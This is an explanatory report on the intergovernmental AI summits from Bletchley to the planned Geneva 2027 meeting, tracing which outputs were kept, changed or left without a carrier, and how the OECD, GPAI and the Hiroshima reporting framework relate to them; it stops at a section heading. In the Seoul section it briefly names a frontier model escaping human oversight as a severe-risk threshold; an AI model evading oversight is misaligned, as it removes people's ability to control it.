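# What happened to the outputs of the AI summits after each host moved on

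## What are the AI summits, and what did they leave to be followed up?

The AI summits are intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence. The first took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, followed by summits in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The next is in Geneva in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates plans to host in 2028. Heads of government and ministers attend, along with AI company executives, researchers and civil society groups. Each summit so far has ended with a declaration or statement that governments could sign, along with projects and promises such as a scientific report, a network of testing institutes and company pledges to write safety rules.

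These texts are not treaties, and the series has no permanent office. After a summit closes, the next host or another willing organization may continue the work it started, but sometimes nobody does.

### The four summits

In 2018, a House of Lords committee proposed that London host a global AI summit by the end of 2019 (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). The UK government did not hold one until 1 and 2 November 2023, when it brought about 150 people to Bletchley Park to discuss the safety of "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). New Zealand added its name in October 2024.

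The more concrete decisions are in two companion papers. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the countries present agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. A British ministry commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the group writing it, with an advisory panel from the participating countries. A smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, met the leading AI companies and planned for governments to test new models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out the terms. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests models, as its own contribution. The chair also recorded eight topics for later summits, including whether voluntary promises would eventually need a legal basis and whether developers should have to prove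 a model safe before releasing it.

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit together on 21 and 22 May 2024, partly online, and widened the agenda from safety to include "innovation" and "inclusivity". The summit produced three government texts, all available in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). On the first day the leaders of ten countries and the EU, the same eleven parties that had met the companies at Bletchley, signed the Seoul Declaration. In an annex they stated their ambition to develop an international network to advance the science of AI safety, and they commended the new AI safety institutes. On the second day ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement, which set out to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks become severe, for example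 if it could help someone build a biological weapon or escape human oversight.

China did not sign the ministerial text, according to the law firm Freshfields's *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* and the list of signatories in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The UK release says that Chinese officials, academics and companies did attend in person. One Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* groups the 16 signatories by region. In these voluntary commitments, AI companies promise to publish safety frameworks that explain how they will measure the risks of their most advanced models. More organizations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

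France hosted the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair and participants from over 100 countries. The French organizers shifted the focus from safety to jobs, energy and AI in the public interest. In the closing statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), the signatories announced a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency (IEA), and called for a network of observatories on AI and work. France and the UN Environment Programme also announced a coalition for sustainable AI.

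China signed the declaration in Paris, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Most coverage led with their refusal, including the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. A British spokesman said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided "harder questions" on national security, DW reported. US officials, by contrast, reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity, according to *France's AI Action Summit* by the Washington think tank CSIS. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that too much regulation could kill the industry. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, by the Indian institute MP-IDSA, suggests that Britain may also have wanted to avoid antagonizing Washington, but its only evidence is the general state of relations between the two countries.

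India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It was by far the largest: *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) puts attendance in the hundreds of thousands, with representatives of more than 100 countries. Sources disagree on the dates because a week of events surrounded the political meeting; the declaration is dated 19 February. This time the United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed the text. It was easy to endorse because endorsers only took note of, or recognized, nine voluntary products, from a charter on spreading access to AI to a playbook on infrastructure. Fortune, in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". AI companies made separate voluntary promises at the summit.

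### How many signed?

The best count of endorsements for the New Delhi Declaration is 92, from the official list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026): 90 states, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Other published counts start at 86, and nearly all are correct for their date and for what they include. On 21 February, TRT World reported 86 countries and two international organizations in *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026). The Indian state broadcaster News On AIR gave the combined total of 88 in *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Global Government Forum's count of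 89 countries and the EU, in *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026), also comes to 91 if the Fund is added.

The number of signatories in Paris is less certain. The Canadian list has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, 60 names in all, and The Brussels Times, in *Paris Summit* (2025), also counted 58 countries on the day. CSIS gives a total of 61 countries and regional blocs, while Climate Action, in *Leaders from government, business and international organisations*, gives 61 countries plus the two blocs, or 63. Business Recorder reported in *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) that the French presidency had said more countries might sign, so late signatures probably account for the difference.

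Which governments signed matters more than how many did. Only 19 countries and the EU appear on all four of the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministerial text, the first Paris list and the New Delhi list, and that includes New Zealand, which signed late. China, the United States and the United Kingdom are each missing from one. Nigeria signed the first three texts but is not on the New Delhi list. Most of the governments at New Delhi had therefore never made the promises agreed in Seoul.

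### No treaty, no members, no office

The AI summits create no legal duties for the governments that take part, unlike an international organization, which usually rests on a treaty that binds its members. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records EU governments' approval of the Paris statement as the approval of an "NBI", or non-binding instrument. The series also has no membership rules, so the government that hosts each summit sets the agenda and decides whom to invite. It has no budget of its own and no secretariat, a permanent office whose staff would prepare the meetings, keep the records and track commitments between summits.

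*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo written shortly before Paris, describes the result as an "improvised sequence of summits". Velasco and colleagues argue that the series depends on each host's ability to organize a complex event quickly and win commitments, and that later hosts may lack the first hosts' expertise in AI safety. They also count the informality as a strength, because governments met regularly without first having to negotiate a framework, and companies had the next summit as a date to work to. The memo's thirty authors included insiders such as Bengio and two people who worked at Google DeepMind, a company that took part at Bletchley.

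Nobody in the AI summit series has the job of following up on promises. In an organization with a secretariat, officials list each promise, ask the governments concerned before the next meeting what they have done, and put the answers on the agenda. Each new summit host can find earlier promises on its predecessors' websites, but it doesn't have to report on what became of them. The gaps between summits have also grown, from about six months between Bletchley and Seoul to sixteen between New Delhi and Geneva, so a project that nobody is responsible for can now go unattended for longer.

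The summit texts have become less specific about where follow-up will happen. At Bletchley the participants knew that South Korea and France would host next, and in Seoul the ministers tied their main promises to the Paris summit. The Paris signatories named several meetings at which to "follow up on our commitments", including a summit in Kigali and a UNESCO forum in Thailand, but not the New Delhi summit. The New Delhi endorsers said only that they looked forward to continued cooperation, and named no meeting.

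Soft wording makes follow-up harder still. The British press release on Seoul described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", but the ministers signed something weaker. They "plan to collaborate" on identifying thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before Paris. No government or office had the task of writing those proposals. In New Delhi the governments mostly took note of things, which commits them to almost nothing, so one can check only whether those things exist and whether anyone uses them.

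### How to judge a promise

Following a summit output starts with finding its carrier, the organization or group that took responsibility for it after the summit closed. The carrier may be a ministry, a group of companies, a new foundation, or a standing organization, meaning a body such as the IEA that has staff and a budget, exists between summits, and does not depend on the current host. A carrier can keep a project going without help from later hosts, but those hosts will know about it only if the series has institutional memory: records, staff and routines that track what earlier summits promised and what has happened since.

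Each promise gets one of four verdicts. It is *kept* if the carrier did what the text promised, and *changed* if the work continued with a different purpose or content. It has *lapsed* if the next summit has passed and no action or report can be found. It is *unclear* if the evidence is too thin to choose. The standard is the text the parties signed, not the press release about it.

In an invented example, ministers at a summit promise a public register of AI accidents in hospitals, open before the next summit, and the host's health ministry agrees to run it. Checking the promise means looking for the register, reading what is in it, and searching the next summit's papers for any mention of it. If the ministry opens a website on time but fills it with success stories about AI in hospitals, the verdict is *changed*, because the carrier kept working but on something else. If the site lists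 accidents instead, the verdict is *kept*. If there is no site and no word of one after the next summit, the verdict is *lapsed*. If a minister claims in a speech that the register is running, but nobody outside the ministry can find it, the verdict is *unclear*.

*Lapsed* is the least certain of the four, because it rests on finding no sign of activity, and a project can continue without publicity. It also cannot yet apply to anything from New Delhi, because the next summit has not taken place.

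The table lists the main outputs, with the deadlines and responsible bodies set at the summits. "None named" means the governments did not assign the work to a particular body.

| Summit | Output | Promise | Deadline | Intended carrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley 2023 | State of the Science report | Assess the capabilities and risks of frontier AI | Final version before the Paris summit (set in Seoul) | Writing group under Bengio, commissioned by a British ministry |
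| Bletchley 2023 | Safety testing plan | Test new models before and after release | None | Governments and AI companies; in Britain, the AI Safety Institute |
| Bletchley 2023 | Eight topics for later | Return to stronger policies, such as a legal footing for voluntary promises | Future summits | The next hosts |
| Seoul 2024 | Network for AI safety science | Link national AI safety institutes and similar bodies | None | The institutes |
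| Seoul 2024 | Severe-risk thresholds | Develop proposals on when a model's risks become severe | Before the Paris summit | 27 governments and the EU; no lead named |
| Seoul 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Publish safety frameworks | Before the Paris summit | The companies that signed |
| Paris 2025 | Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator | Support public-interest AI projects and connect existing ones | None | Its founding members |
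| Paris 2025 | Observatory on energy and AI | Collect data on AI's electricity needs | Launch on 10 April 2025 | IEA |
| Paris 2025 | Network of observatories on work | Study the effects of AI on jobs | None | None named |
| Paris 2025 | Coalition for sustainable AI | Bring companies together on AI's environmental impact | None | France, the UN Environment Programme and companies |
| New Delhi 2026 | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Widen access to basic AI resources | None | None named |
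| New Delhi 2026 | Global AI Impact Commons | Help others copy successful uses of AI | None | None named |
| New Delhi 2026 | Trusted AI Commons | Collect tools, benchmarks and good practice for secure AI | None | None named |
| New Delhi 2026 | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Pool AI research capacity across regions | None | Participating institutions |
| New Delhi 2026 | Platform on AI for social empowerment | Exchange knowledge and practices | None | None named |
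| New Delhi 2026 | Two sets of principles and two playbooks | Guide reskilling, workforce policy and efficient, resilient AI | None | None named |

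## How does one host hand over to the next without a secretariat?

AI summit hosts hand over by keeping their officials in contact, helping with each other's events and sometimes sharing the chairmanship. No rule requires any of this. How much a new host learns from the old one, and how much of the old agenda it keeps, depends on the two governments.

### Why governments choose loose arrangements

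The political scientists Felicity Vabulas and Duncan Snidal set out the usual explanation in *Organization without Delegation* (2013), which examines informal intergovernmental organizations. These are groups of states that meet regularly and share aims but have no treaty or permanent secretariat. The G7 and the G20 are the best-known examples. Governments can set up such a group in months because no parliament has to ratify anything, and they can change its subject when events change. They also give up very little sovereignty, since no outside official has the right to inspect what they do.

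The lack of central staff causes problems later, because nobody collects information for the whole group and each government knows about the others mostly what they choose to tell. A government that loses interest in a promise can drop it without explanation. Vabulas and Snidal therefore expect states to prefer informality when a problem is new and they want to move quickly, and a formal organization when they need to hold each other to commitments for years.

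Bletchley fits Vabulas and Snidal's theory well. In 2023 governments were unsure how dangerous frontier AI was, and a treaty would have taken years to negotiate. The theory predicts that summits will agree on texts easily, but that promises that require governments to check on each other will fade. The AI summits are also looser than the groups Vabulas and Snidal had in mind, because those groups have a known membership, while the host of each AI summit chooses whom to invite. If the theory is right, these promises should fade more at the AI summits than in the G7.

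*International Organizations as Orchestrators* (2015), by Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Snidal and Bernhard Zangl, describes how an organizer without authority can get things done through "orchestration". The organizer wants to influence others, such as companies or governments, but cannot give them orders and lacks the staff to do the work itself. It offers money, information or public endorsement to another organization that already has similar aims. That organization then does the work, but is free to refuse or stop. Orchestration works best if suitable partners exist and the organizer is prominent enough for its endorsement to be worth having.

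France did something like this in Paris when it launched the observatory on AI's energy use with the IEA, which already had energy statisticians. The theory predicts that an output will last after its host moves on if the carrier had its own reasons to want it, and will lapse if it has no carrier. It also predicts some drift, because a host cannot stop a carrier from changing the project to suit its own interests.

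The theory applies only loosely to summits. Abbott and his co-authors wrote about international organizations, which stay in place and can renew their support every year. A summit host moves on after one meeting, and its successor may prefer other partners.

### How a country becomes host

The most detailed account of how governments pick a host comes from Swiss civil servants. UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026) contains papers that the two ministries drafted for the Swiss cabinet in May and December 2025. UVEK's responsibilities include communications, and EDA is the foreign ministry. The papers are consultation drafts rather than decisions, and the civil servants who wrote them wanted Geneva to host the 2027 summit. But they were briefing their own ministers, who needed to know how the process worked.

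In May the officials wrote that there was no formal process for naming a host, though "a kind of troika" had developed informally between the previous, current and next hosts. In December they described a simpler custom and did not use the word "troika". They said the country holding a summit has a say in where the next one takes place, so India would decide where to hold the 2027 summit.

A troika of this kind has a practical problem, because the next host can't join until it has been chosen. In December 2025, two months before the New Delhi summit, Switzerland was still waiting for India to officially accept its bid to host in 2027, and other countries wanted to host that year too. Swiss officials expected an answer only shortly before the summit.

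Switzerland campaigned to host the summit. Its draft budget set aside CHF 130,000 for the bid, including a stand at the New Delhi exhibition, a Swiss event there and another at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The Swiss also lobbied the Indian government through several channels and spoke to countries that supported their bid. A candidate has good reason to help the current host and little reason to ask awkward questions about what happened to the promises of earlier summits.

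Albert Rösti, the minister who heads UVEK, had been interested since Bletchley. During the Paris summit he suggested Geneva for 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland*. At the same summit the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced that India would hold the next one. The timing of Rösti's suggestion seems odd, because UVEK and EDA also report close contact with the Indian organizers from December 2024, two months before Paris. Either the choice of India was less settled than it now looks, or Rösti suggested 2026 in the hope of hosting in a later year.

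### From safety to action to impact

Britain only partially handed over to South Korea, because it co-hosted the Seoul summit. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and President Yoon Suk Yeol co-chaired the leaders' session by video link. The British government published the Seoul texts and kept the public list of companies that had signed the safety commitments. Velasco and colleagues treat the wider agenda in Seoul as a modest change, because the talks could cover the benefits of the most advanced systems while still focusing on those systems.

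Co-hosting preserves knowledge from one summit to the next only while the people who have it stay in office. By the time the Paris summit opened, Sunak had lost an election and South Korea's parliament had impeached Yoon.

France had known since the Bletchley summit that it would host, so it had about 15 months to prepare. It also inherited the clearest list of tasks of any host, because three of the promises made in Seoul were due before the Paris summit. Yet the subject changed most at this handover. The French organizers called their meeting the AI Action Summit and added separate tracks on topics such as the future of work, and innovation and culture. The Swiss officials thought France also wanted to present itself as a center of technology.

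Before the summit, Velasco and colleagues warned that topics not specific to advanced AI bring in a much larger group of companies and could entangle the series in other disputes, such as the one over regulating social media. They also acknowledged that a wider agenda might include more countries. Organizers exchanged experience informally at this stage. For example, representatives of the teams behind earlier summits attended a workshop that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group, held for their memo.

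Modi co-chaired the Paris summit and opened it with President Emmanuel Macron, a year before India hosted its own. The Indian government could see closely how France ran the event, and the two governments had ample opportunity to agree on what should continue. If they did agree, little of it appeared in the Paris statement. It is unclear which files or unfinished tasks, if any, French officials gave their Indian counterparts.

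India renamed the series again, as the AI Impact Summit, and arranged it around three "sutras", or guiding principles: People, Progress and Planet. The think tank site Digital Watch, in *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI*, summarises the summits as existential risk at Bletchley, innovation and security in Seoul, economic and societal impact in Paris, and development and inclusion in New Delhi. This gets the direction right but oversimplifies, because the governments at Bletchley discussed more than human extinction and the New Delhi summit still produced a collection of tools for secure AI. A government that joined the series in 2026 found a different main subject from the one Britain had chosen in 2023.

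### From India to Switzerland, with the Emirates already waiting

The Swiss government left better records of its handover than any earlier host. Its cabinet, the Federal Council, decided on 25 June 2025 to seek the 2027 summit and told two ministries to work with India, according to the council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). From that autumn, Swiss diplomats contacted the Indian government at several levels. Switzerland served as a co-chair in the working groups for the New Delhi summit and planned a joint event with India in Davos. A brochure for sponsors presented this involvement as a way to ensure continuity.

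On 28 January 2026 the Swiss Federal Council reported in *AI Summit 2027* (2026) that it had secured the money and that the final decision would come in Delhi. President Guy Parmelin then met Modi on 19 February and announced at a working session in New Delhi, with Modi present, that Geneva would host the summit.

Nearly all of these contacts concern the right to host. The Swiss officials deliberately waited to decide on content, arguing in December 2025 that any theme they chose would soon be out of date and that they should first see what New Delhi produced. They sought ideas from Swiss federal offices and from interested groups outside government, who sent in more than 80 suggestions. Both are sensible ways to plan a conference, but they mean that the agenda started from what people in Switzerland wanted to discuss rather than what earlier summits had left undone.

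In the May 2025 draft, UVEK and EDA gave five reasons for wanting a summit: to showcase Swiss AI research and business, to act as a bridge between rival powers, to strengthen Geneva as a seat of international organizations, to connect AI with international law, and to encourage Swiss companies to use the technology. They were particularly worried that the UN headquarters in New York and governments in the Gulf were drawing digital policy away from Geneva. None of the five reasons was to finish the work of Bletchley, Seoul or Paris. A host that pays for a summit can properly expect something in return, and it gains more from a new name and theme than from a good report on promises made by others.

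Parmelin also said in New Delhi that Switzerland looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, which will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Indian outlet BOOM reported in *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* that the Emirates would be a partner for the Geneva summit.

This does not match the custom Swiss officials had described two months earlier, in which the current host helps choose the next one. Under that custom, Switzerland should have helped choose the 2028 host in the run-up to Geneva, but the Emirates had already been chosen 16 months before the Geneva summit. The two countries may have been rival candidates who divided the years between them, which would explain the timing, but neither government has confirmed this in its announcements.

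India, Switzerland and the Emirates knew from February 2026 that they would follow one another. No hosts had had that much notice since Bletchley. The three could form a formal troika, as Velasco and colleagues recommend, but the Swiss government's announcements between January and August 2026 mention no such group. As far as the public record shows, the troika remained an informal practice up to December 2026.

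### The preparations for Geneva

The summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, an exhibition center in Geneva, back to back with AI for Good, a yearly conference that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, has run since 2017. Swiss officials chose this timing partly to save money. AI for Good already attracts more than 5,000 people, so many of the guests will be in town anyway, and the ITU and others can provide the side events that Switzerland did not want to pay for. This small-scale orchestration gives Geneva an experienced partner for the week of the summit, but it does not make the ITU responsible for what governments promise there.

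Switzerland was slow to settle on a theme. According to BOOM, Parmelin said in New Delhi that Geneva would focus on international law and commonly accepted global rules. A day later, in *From New Delhi to Geneva* (2026), the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider told delegates that his government had not yet decided on a focus. He also made the clearest promise of continuity by any incoming host, saying that Switzerland would build on the outcomes of all four earlier summits and try not to duplicate what already worked, such as the OECD, GPAI and the UN's forums. He did not list those outcomes.

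*Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports the Swiss cabinet's August decision on the theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and on two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Safety is again a stated aim, alongside the economic hopes of Paris and New Delhi, but the headline no longer mentions international law. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page by the Swiss communications office BAKOM, says the organizers want to leave room for new developments and are inviting governments, companies and researchers to hold preparatory events under the title "Road to Geneva".

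The cabinet also appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its Delegate for the summit. From 2016 to 2025 she led CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many governments fund jointly. She coordinates the preparations, approaches governments and companies at a high level, and is to propose possible results. UVEK leads the administrative work. Gianotti took up the role six months after New Delhi, so the ministries had handled the contacts with India before then. The tasks the cabinet gave her do not include tracking earlier commitments.

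Money limits what the organizers can do. The cabinet estimated the cost of the main event at about CHF 6 million. UVEK and EDA put the British summit at about CHF 43 million and the French one at €13 million excluding security. Their detailed budget from December 2025 came to CHF 5.4 million including a reserve. It allotted CHF 2.9 million to the venue, logistics and security, CHF 575,000 to communications and CHF 85,000 to the working groups that will prepare the content. It had no line for checking on past promises or following up on new ones after the summit. Civil servants could still do this work, because the ministries cover staff costs separately, but nobody had planned for it as a separate task.

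Sponsors pay part of the summit's costs. A draft price list offered companies that paid at least CHF 250,000 a place on a panel in the official program. In August the cabinet stated that contributions would not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political outcomes. The offer is consistent with that statement if the panels do not affect what the ministers agree, but it would still give paying companies access that others do not get.

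To keep costs down, Switzerland is mainly inviting ministers rather than heads of government. Swiss officials estimated that hosting leaders would add several million francs for security and protocol. They cited Seoul as a precedent for a ministerial meeting, but admitted that it received far less attention than the summits at Bletchley and in Paris, which leaders attended. Seoul is only a partial precedent, since leaders signed the Seoul Declaration online. Leaders' attendance also matters for follow-up, because Velasco and colleagues credit the presence of heads of state with pushing governments and companies to act.

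At AI for Good in July 2026, Rösti said that Switzerland wanted to establish stable and effective processes for international dialogue on AI, NDTV (2026) reported. This went further than earlier hosts had and came close to admitting that the series lacks such processes. But he did not say what they would be, and the cabinet's August decision mentions only partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches with a lasting impact. In September he described a more domestic purpose to a Swiss business audience. The most important goal, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026), was to show that Switzerland is the best place to invest in AI projects.

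In October 2026, members of all six groups in the Swiss parliament asked the government to put global risks at the center of the summit, provide more resources and work towards results that others could verify, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. Their motions ask Switzerland to push for common minimum standards on the extreme risks of the most capable models and to support an international network for shared safety standards and independent evaluation. Leaders had already called for a similar network in Seoul.

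Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reports that the government had rejected a separate motion on international rules for severe AI risks, though it partly shared the concern. It was willing to accept the cross-party motions but gave no reasons, according to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*. Gerhard Andrey, one of the members behind those motions, wrote in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* that the government had become more ambitious after some initial hesitation. Andrey is hardly neutral. Accepting a motion at home also doesn't bind any other country.

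Swiss members of parliament will deserve much of the credit if the extreme risks discussed at Bletchley return to the agenda in Geneva. No previous host had handed them the subject, and they took it up because AI systems were developing so fast. The National Council, the lower house, was due to decide on the motions next.

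## Which summit outputs did the OECD take on?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) took on very few of the projects that AI summits started. The only one it has clearly agreed to help with is the Trusted AI Commons, a planned collection of AI testing tools that came out of the New Delhi summit. The OECD is a Paris-based organization of 38 mostly wealthy countries. Its staff collect statistics, compare national policies and help governments agree on common standards, including the AI principles its members adopted in 2019. Some of the staff work on AI all year, which makes the OECD an obvious organization to carry on summit outputs.

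The OECD's name appears around the summits far more often than that because it also presents its own research there and, at the G7's request, runs a reporting system for AI companies, which it opened three days before the Paris summit. Neither the research nor the reporting system began as a summit promise, so neither counts as follow-up to one. The table lists them separately and adds the Paris outputs that other international bodies took on.

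| Work | Who asked for it | Who carries it | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD papers and panels in New Delhi | The OECD itself | OECD | Not a summit promise |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | G7 | OECD | Kept, as a G7 promise |
| Trusted AI Commons | New Delhi summit | No lead named; OECD and GPAI contribute | Unclear |
| Materials for the working group on human capital | New Delhi summit | OECD | Unclear |
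| Observatory on energy and AI | Paris summit | IEA | Unclear |
| Coalition for sustainable AI | Paris summit | France, the UN Environment Programme and the ITU | Unclear |
| Network of observatories on work | Paris summit | None named | Unclear |

### Research presented in New Delhi

The OECD timed seven papers for the weeks around the New Delhi summit, according to its notice to journalists (OECD, 2026). They included a guide for companies on preventing harm from AI and an index of how well governments follow the OECD's AI principles. OECD staff also organized panels, including one on company transparency with Infosys, Microsoft and a Japanese ministry, and one on AI in food and farming with the Dutch government.

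The summit organizers had not assigned any of these papers. The guide and the index help the OECD apply its own standards, and it could have published them at any other time. In his speech, Secretary-General Mathias Cormann likewise described what the OECD offers governments, such as benchmarks and a common format for reporting AI incidents, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*. A summit gives the OECD an audience of ministers, but the OECD was already doing this work, so nobody needs to take responsibility for it afterwards.

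One item is closer to a summit task. Before the summit, the OECD's *Turning AI ambition into action* said the OECD would support the summit's working group on human capital with materials to help governments identify skills needs, close training gaps and monitor the results. The New Delhi governments later took note of principles on reskilling, which is much the same subject. The verdict is *unclear* because the OECD did not name the materials in advance, so it is hard to tell whether it delivered them.

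### How GPAI joined the OECD

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) started in 2020 as a separate group with fifteen founding members, who wanted to bring governments and AI experts together. The OECD housed its secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that expired at the end of 2023. GPAI's members failed to negotiate a replacement, so they extended the agreement for six months and asked a working group to find a lasting solution.

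The working group offered two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or merge with the OECD's own work on AI and keep the GPAI name. A council of members chose the merger in March 2024, according to a concept note for GPAI's ministers (GPAI, 2024). The OECD and GPAI announced the merger in July 2024 at a GPAI meeting in New Delhi, which India hosted as GPAI's chair that year (OECD, 2024). That meeting was separate from the AI summit India held in the same city in February 2026. The merger happened because an agreement was expiring, not because the Bletchley or Seoul summit had requested it.

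The merged partnership began with 44 countries and now has 46, plus the EU, according to OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. It includes every OECD member and eight non-member countries: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Members and non-members of the OECD have equal rights in GPAI's discussions and decisions.

Delegates from all members meet at least twice a year in the Plenary. They decide by consensus on the program of work, new members and which reports to publish, so a single country can block a project. A smaller Steering Group prepares these decisions, and ministers set the general direction in the GPAI Council. Companies, trade unions and civil society groups can join the discussions but have no say in the decisions.

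GPAI's chair changes regularly, like the host of the AI summits, but its staff stay. Under the concept note, OECD officials draft the reports, send documents to delegates three weeks before a meeting, write summaries of events and update the databases. Countries that don't already pay into the OECD's core budget contribute €20,000 a year to GPAI, compared with the €54,000 that members paid before the merger.

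GPAI therefore already has the records, staff and routines that the AI summits lack, and the governments of the first five summit hosts, from Britain to Switzerland, all belong to it. But its staff follow a program that GPAI's members approve rather than working for the summits, and a summit host can add to that program only if every other member agrees. The concept note gave the staff no duty to prepare AI summits, keep their records or ask governments about promises made there.

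In January 2025, six months after the merger, a civil society article on the OECD's website, *The AI Action Summit and beyond*, also pointed out the gap. It proposed a shared record of discussions, decisions and action points, and mentioned permanent staff as one option.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency. One result was a voluntary code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced AI systems, with 11 actions on matters such as risk assessment and incident reporting. The next year, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor whether organizations that adopted the code were applying it, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024).

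The G7 gave the OECD the job of developing the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, and the Paris summit gave it publicity. The OECD tested a questionnaire in mid-2024 and opened it for general use on 7 February 2025. The invitation to the launch, OECD's *Launch of the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025), presented the framework as a direct outcome of the G7 process. The framework can look like a summit output because the French government helped to host the launch, and a later article on the OECD's site, *Shaping trustworthy AI*, places the launch "at the French AI Action Summit".

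An organization that wants to take part fills in the questionnaire online. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists the questionnaire's seven areas: identifying risks, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication (ways to show where a text or image came from), safety research, and advancing human and global interests. The OECD then publishes the full answers under the organization's name and invites it to update them every year. After each round, OECD staff analyze the reports together.

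The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025 (OECD, *A milestone in international AI transparency*). There were 25 by the end of that year and still 25 on 4 May 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the US research group CAIDP. On 28 May 2026, again at an event alongside a G7 meeting, the OECD released a simpler version 2.0 of the questionnaire. It aims to attract smaller companies and has separate questions for organizations that develop models, build applications or only use AI. The OECD's launch report lists more than 50 organizations that had pledged to complete it (OECD, 2026).

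The public list held 60 reports on 30 November 2026. The OECD had published 35 of them since the start of October. The 60 reports come from about 44 organizations, because many that reported in 2025, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, did so again in 2026. Only about 20 of the organizations that made a pledge in May had a new report on the list. Amazon, SoftBank and the French AI company Mistral AI were among those without one. More may follow, since the OECD accepts reports at any time and published 31 of the new ones on a single day, a month after its September cut-off.

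The OECD does not check whether the reports are true. According to its website, staff do not "review, screen, verify, or redact" what organizations submit, and taking part does not certify that an organization follows the code. The G7 asked for a way to monitor companies, but the result mostly publishes what companies report about themselves. Readers have to make their own comparisons between companies' answers, or between a company's answers and what it has said elsewhere. Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026) assessed the first round for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and found that documenting their practices had benefited the companies internally and externally. Those benefits give companies a reason to keep taking part, but they are little evidence of whether the companies' safety practices are good.

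The G7 wrote the code for developers of advanced AI, but participants now include the Paris public transport operator RATP, a Korean preparatory school and several small consultancies. Orchestration theory predicts this kind of drift, because the OECD had good reason to want more reports and smaller companies were an easy source. A rising number of reports therefore doesn't necessarily mean that more developers of the most powerful models are disclosing their practices.

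The framework overlaps with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul but does not replace them. Both are voluntary and deal with how companies assess and manage risk. But in Seoul, companies promised to publish their own safety frameworks for their most advanced models, while the Hiroshima questionnaire asks about a wider range of practices and is open to organizations that build no models. A company could complete it every year without keeping its Seoul promise. The OECD warns that taking part is not equivalent to complying with any other framework. The participants also differ. Zhipu.ai, the Chinese company that signed in Seoul, has not published a Hiroshima report.

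As a G7 promise, the framework counts as *kept*, because the OECD built what the G7 asked for and still runs it. Unlike most AI summit outputs, the work went to a named organization that already had the staff to do it, so it continued as the G7 presidency passed from Japan to Italy, Canada and France, each with its own priorities.

### The Trusted AI Commons

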